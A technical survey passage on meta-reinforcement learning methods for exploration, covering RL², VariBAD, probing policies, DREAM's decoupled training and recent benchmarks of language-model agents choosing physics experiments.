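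In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) let an agent spend several episodes in one environment before moving to another chosen at random. They call each such series of episodes a trial. The policy is a recurrent neural network that updates its internal memory at every step, using the new state, the last action, the last reward and a signal that marks the end of an episode. This memory carries over between episodes in a trial and resets at the start of each new trial. Training adjusts the network's weights to maximise the total reward over a trial.

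As in Bayes-adaptive planning, the agent gets no bonus for information, so exploring helps only by raising rewards later in the trial. If a trial in the corridor consists of two trips, training should therefore favour a push on the strip when the detour lowers the reward by less than 2.3. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the agent learns about a new floor only through its memory.

Duan and colleagues tested RL² on slot machines with unknown odds and on random environments with ten states, five actions and unknown dynamics and rewards. In the random environments, RL² beat the best hand-designed method over 10 episodes, with a total reward of 156 against 150, but lost over 100 episodes, 1,914 against 1,974. On 50 slot machines with 500 plays, it earned 439, against 464 for the Gittins index, a method close to the Bayes-optimal solution. The same network matched the Gittins index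 when trained to imitate it, so the network could represent a better strategy than the one reinforcement learning found.

*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) examines when a purely greedy objective produces exploration. In slot-machine problems and grid worlds, agents sought information when the environments had recurring structure and the agents had memory. The paper proposes a third condition, that training must credit early actions for rewards that arrive much later.

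### A policy that acts on a belief

RL²'s memory can hold a belief about the hidden parameter, but nothing in its training asks for one. VariBAD, the method of Zintgraf and colleagues, does ask for one. A recurrent encoder reads everything that has happened so far and produces the mean and standard deviation of a short vector m, which stands for whatever is hidden. A decoder then uses m to predict the states and rewards of the whole trial, including steps that the encoder has not seen yet. The training maximises

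return + λ × sum over steps of (accuracy of the predictions − change in the belief),

where λ is a weight and the change in the belief is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the previous belief to the new one. The policy receives the current state together with the mean and standard deviation of m.

To predict the results of pushes on the test strip, m has to encode the grip. Before the first push, the standard deviation of m should be large, and the policy can learn to push when it is near the strip and the standard deviation is large. VariBAD thus approximates Bayes-adaptive planning without planning in the new environment.

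In a grid of 25 cells with a hidden goal, VariBAD performed as well as a policy that knew the goal's location by the third episode and in later ones. The Bayes-optimal policy reached this level in the second episode and Thompson sampling in the sixth. Zintgraf and colleagues also used four simulated running tasks, in which only VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode. One task varied the physical parameters of a robot called Walker. This is the closest test to identifying hidden friction or mass, but a robot probably learns about its own body from nearly any step it takes, so the agents did not need to search for an informative region.

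### A short probe before the task

Another design gives the agent a separate exploration policy that runs before the task. In *Environment Probing Interaction Policies*, Zhou, Pinto and Gupta (2019) trained a ten-action probe by rewarding it for making the dynamics easier to predict. They first recorded transitions from a task policy in many environments. For some transitions, they put different environments into the same state and applied the same action, so that any difference in outcome came from the hidden parameters. One network predicted the next state from the state and action, and a second network also received a summary of the probe. The probe's reward was the first network's error minus the second's.

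The task policy then received the same summary. Zhou and colleagues tested it on Hopper, a one-legged robot with eight hidden parameters (masses, joint damping and ground friction), and on Striker, an arm that hits an object of unknown mass and damping towards a target.

| Policy | Hopper: reward (higher is better) | Striker: distance from target in metres |
|---|---|---|
| One policy for all environments | 1,025 | 0.297 |
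| Ten random actions as the probe | 1,101 | 0.410 |
| Last ten steps of the task itself | 1,143 | 0.259 |
| Recurrent policy | 917 | 0.418 |
| Explicit parameter estimates | 1,033 | 1.113 |
| Probe trained on the task's reward | 1,057 | 0.458 |
| Probe trained on prediction | 1,303 | 0.162 |
| Policy that knows the parameters | 1,474 | 0.133 |

The Striker result is more convincing, because on Hopper the lead over the next-best method was about as large as the variation between runs. The probe also had an advantage, since it did not use up any of the episode and the robot returned to its starting position afterwards. When the task instead began wherever the probe had left the robot, the reward on Hopper fell to 1,193, which was still the best of the group, and the lead over the single policy on Striker disappeared.

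A fixed probe length can also be a problem. In the corridor, a probe of ten actions would bring the robot to the strip but leave no actions for pushing.

### The circular training problem

The probe trained on the task's reward did worse than the one trained on prediction. Zhou and colleagues explain that the task can go well even after a bad probe, and the probe is then rewarded. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) identified a deeper problem with RL², VariBAD and other methods that train exploration and the task together. Exploration earns a reward only if the task policy can use what it found, and the task policy learns to use information only if exploration has found some, but both are poor at the start of training.

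Suppose again that each action in the corridor carries a penalty of 0.05, so the detour to the strip carries a total penalty of 1.05. The robot has learned to take the long route every time, and two habits could change.

| | Always takes the long route | Picks the route from the result of the push |
|---|---|---|
| No detour | 6 | 6 |
| Detour and one push | 4.95 | 6.45 |

The best behaviour is in the bottom right, but changing only one habit never helps. A robot that starts making the detour loses 1.05, so training makes the detour less likely. Reacting correctly to a push gains the robot nothing if it never pushes, so training doesn't reinforce that reaction. The robot can learn the best behaviour only if it happens to do both often enough during training for the combination to be reinforced.

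### How DREAM separates the two

Liu and colleagues' method, DREAM, avoids the circle by giving the task policy the information it needs before exploration can find it. The training has four parts:

1. **Label the environments.** Each training environment gets a label, such as a serial number.
2. **Train the task policy from the label.** An encoder network turns the label into a code z with some random noise added. The task policy sees the state and z, so it can learn what to do in each environment without any exploration.
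3. **Squeeze the code.** The encoder and the task policy maximise return − λ × I(z; label), where I is the mutual information between the code and the label. Information that does not raise the return only adds to the penalty, so the encoder learns to leave it out. This limit is the information bottleneck.
4. **Train the exploration policy to recover the code.** A decoder network guesses z from what the agent has seen while exploring. The reward for each exploration step is

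log q(z | everything seen, including this step) − log q(z | everything seen before it) − c,

where q is the probability the decoder gives to the correct code and c is a small cost per step.

In a new environment the label is useless, because the encoder was not trained on it. Instead, the agent explores, the decoder turns the agent's observations into a code, and the task policy acts on that code. Liu and colleagues train all the networks together. In every other episode, they give the task policy the decoder's estimate instead of the encoder's code, so that the policy also learns to handle imperfect estimates.

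If the training corridors differ in grip and wall colour, the label carries 2 bits, but the code keeps only 1 because the route depends only on grip. Pushing on the strip gives an average reward of 0.53 bits, and looking at the walls gives none. If the long route were worth 11, the code would carry no information and the exploration policy would learn to stop immediately.

### What Liu and colleagues prove

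Liu and colleagues prove that if both of their separate objectives are fully optimised, the agent earns as much after exploring as a policy that knew the label from the start. The proof assumes that the networks are flexible enough, the exploration episode is long enough, and the agent can visit every transition as often as it needs to. It does not guarantee that training will find this solution. With noisy observations, such as pushes on the strip, any finite number of tests leaves some doubt, so the agent can only come close to earning as much as a policy that knew the label.

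To show how much the circle costs, they analyse an example in which one particular sequence of H actions reveals the label during exploration. In each environment, one other sequence of H actions earns a reward afterwards. With A possible actions, there are A^H sequences and, in this example, the same number of environments. If M is the number of environments and the agents act at random while they learn, the number of trials needed to learn the right exploration is, leaving out constant factors,

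at most A^H × log(A^H) for DREAM, and at least A^(2H) × M × log(A^H) for RL².

With three actions and five steps, A^H and M are both 243, so DREAM needs about 1,300 trials and RL² about 79 million. DREAM's decoder can recognise the revealing sequence soon after the agent first tries it. RL² has to try the revealing sequence and then the rewarded one in the same trial, which has a 1 in 59,049 chance of happening, and it has to do this in every environment.

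The bound for DREAM does not include learning the task. The task policy still has to find the rewarded sequence for each of the 243 labels, which takes about 324,000 trials by the same counting argument. Including these trials reduces the gap from a factor of 59,049 to about 243, and the gap still grows exponentially with H. DREAM also has to find the revealing sequence by chance, so a remote informative region remains hard to find during training.

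### The benchmarks behind the 90%

Liu and colleagues report that DREAM achieved 90% higher returns than earlier methods. They compared it with four:

- **PEARL** infers the task from data and explores by Thompson sampling.
- **E-RL²** is a version of RL² that ignores the rewards earned while exploring.
- **IMPORT** also uses labels, but trains exploration and the task together.
- **VariBAD** conditions its policy on a learned belief.

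In one benchmark, the agent had 20 steps to reach a goal in a grid world. Four coloured buses each led to a different one of the four possible goals, and which bus went to which goal varied between environments. Several grey buses led nowhere useful. There were 576 environments, so a label identifying the environment carried 9.2 bits, but only the 4.6 bits about the coloured buses mattered. DREAM rode three of the coloured buses and worked out the fourth by elimination. Without the bottleneck, it also rode grey buses and ran out of time. In a second version, a map showed where the buses went, and DREAM learned to read it.

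In a cooking task, the agent had to find out which ingredients were in three fridges. DREAM was nearly optimal even on a combination that Liu and colleagues had kept out of training, while E-RL² earned 3.8 times less. In a three-dimensional maze, a sign behind a barrier gave the colour of the object to collect, and the agent lost 1 point for collecting a wrong one. Only the DREAM agent learned to read the sign. The agents trained end to end learned to avoid all the objects and earned a return near zero.

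Liu and colleagues averaged over only three training runs, and they designed these tests so that exploring and doing the task required different behaviour. The 90% therefore shows how much the circular problem can reduce performance where it is severe. PEARL failed for a different reason. It uses Thompson sampling, which would not read the map even with a perfect belief, just as it never tests the strip in the corridor.

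### From bus routes to friction

The hidden variables in these benchmarks are layouts, goals and signs. When the hidden variable is friction or mass, the simulator already has the true value, which can serve as the environment's label. For real floors, a serial number for each floor would be enough. Liu and colleagues found that giving the same environment three different labels did not reduce DREAM's final performance.

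A serial number does not show that a floor with friction 0.29 is much like one with 0.31, so the encoder has to learn this from the task. If the encoder received the friction value instead, its input would already reflect the similarity. Zhou and colleagues trained with five values of each parameter and tested with values in between, and their probe experiments offer some evidence that learned exploration can handle intermediate values.

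Zhang and Qian (2025), in *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, object to labels for a different reason. They argue that an agent trained with labels gets less practice at inferring the task from its own experience, and may therefore do worse in environments unlike those in training. This matters for a robot on a floor more slippery than any it trained on.

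The bottleneck should carry over well to physical parameters. If the task is always to push a box with 10 N, the code can merge the two boxes that move identically under that force, and the robot needn't spend time telling them apart. This resembles weighting parameters by their effect on the task, but the agent learns the weighting from rewards, without needing a formula for the loss.

One look at a map or sign may be enough, but one physical measurement rarely is. In DREAM, the penalty c determines when the agent stops measuring. Like a fixed bonus, c does not depend on how many trips remain. DREAM also doesn't count rewards lost during exploration, so it suits a robot with a separate test period better than one that has to learn while it works.

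### Newer meta-learning agents

Zhang and Qian's own method, SimBelief, doesn't use labels. It trains the agent to form similar beliefs about two tasks when their rewards and dynamics are similar, so that experience in one helps it recognise the other. In simulated robot tasks with rare rewards, SimBelief beat earlier methods. It may help an agent learn from few rewards, but the agent still learns how to explore from the task's reward.

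*Knowledge Reutilization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same circular problem in walking robots. A robot has to move sensibly to find out its task, but it doesn't know how to move sensibly until it knows the task. The paper's method, ReMAP, learns to infer the task on a simplified agent that has a position and a velocity but no legs. It then freezes this knowledge and trains a separate movement controller for each robot. The final tracking error was 94.75% to 99.79% lower than with earlier methods, and training for four robots took 38 million steps, compared with 160 million for the strongest competitor. The simplification would be a drawback if the hidden parameter were friction or the mass of a leg, because the simplified agent leaves out the dynamics that would reveal it.

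Agents built on language models also use these ideas. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) trains search agents over several attempts at the same question. The designer can mark some attempts as exploration, which earn no reward in training but stay visible to the agent in later attempts. As in E-RL², the agent loses no reward when an exploratory attempt fails. However, exploration is still reinforced only through success in later attempts, so the circular problem remains.

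### Language-model agents that choose their own experiments

Language-model agents may also explore well without special training for a family of environments, because they can reason about what an experiment would show. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverPhysics*, tested this in 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion, such as forces that reverse over time or invisible particles. In each round, the agent chose the starting positions, velocities and charges of test particles and the times at which to measure them. At the end, it submitted an explanation and a program that predicted the motion. The agent passed if the program's predictions had an error below 10% and another language model scored the explanation at least 0.9 out of 1.

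Of the 11 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 26.4% of the worlds on a single attempt and 50% within five attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 21.7% and 36.4%, and the best open model passed 4.5% and 9.1%. Stronger models have appeared since these tests in the spring of 2026.

Wiemann and colleagues also ran a version that drew the particles' starting conditions at random, to test whether the choice of experiments mattered. Both leading models did better when they chose their own experiments. Claude Opus 4.7 kept improving as the number of rounds rose to 16, while GPT-5.5's pass rate hardly changed after four. Wiemann and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 settled on a law early and then only refined its parameters. Open models did about equally well with chosen and random experiments. Even the best models often failed because they had experimented too little. One agent, for example,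 measured at too few different times to notice that the force changed.

In *MAD Physics* (Jain, Bennani and colleagues, 2026), an agent had a budget for measuring a physical system. It could not change the system, but it chose what to measure, when, and how precisely, with more precise measurements using more of the budget. It then predicted the system's later state. Jain and colleagues tested four of Google's Gemini models on problems from classical, fluid and quantum mechanics, with and without instructions based on Bayesian experimental design.

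The instructions reduced the error of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 16 of 18 settings. In classical mechanics with two altered laws at once, the error fell from 38.7 to about 0.5 times the size of the system, which is still poor. The newer Gemini 3 Flash improved in only 11 of 18 settings. Each figure comes from three starting conditions, so small differences mean little.

In one version, Jain and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro the form of the law and asked it to estimate a single hidden constant, which set how strongly an object's recent acceleration made it harder to accelerate in the same direction again. The constant affects motion only after an object has accelerated, so observing steady movement gives no information about it. The estimates were accurate when the constant was zero, as in ordinary physics, and consistently too low when it was not. Jain and colleagues see this as a bias towards standard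 physics. The test doesn't show whether the agent took the wrong measurements or misinterpreted the right ones.

*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) separates learning a rule from using it. Agents play new text games with hidden rules over several episodes, without weight updates. In half of the games, the characters, objects or layouts change between episodes while the rules stay the same, and agents can learn more slowly in these games. The best human players outperformed the best agent. Some agents worked out the rules but still struggled to turn them into a good strategy, so better exploration alone would not be enough for them.
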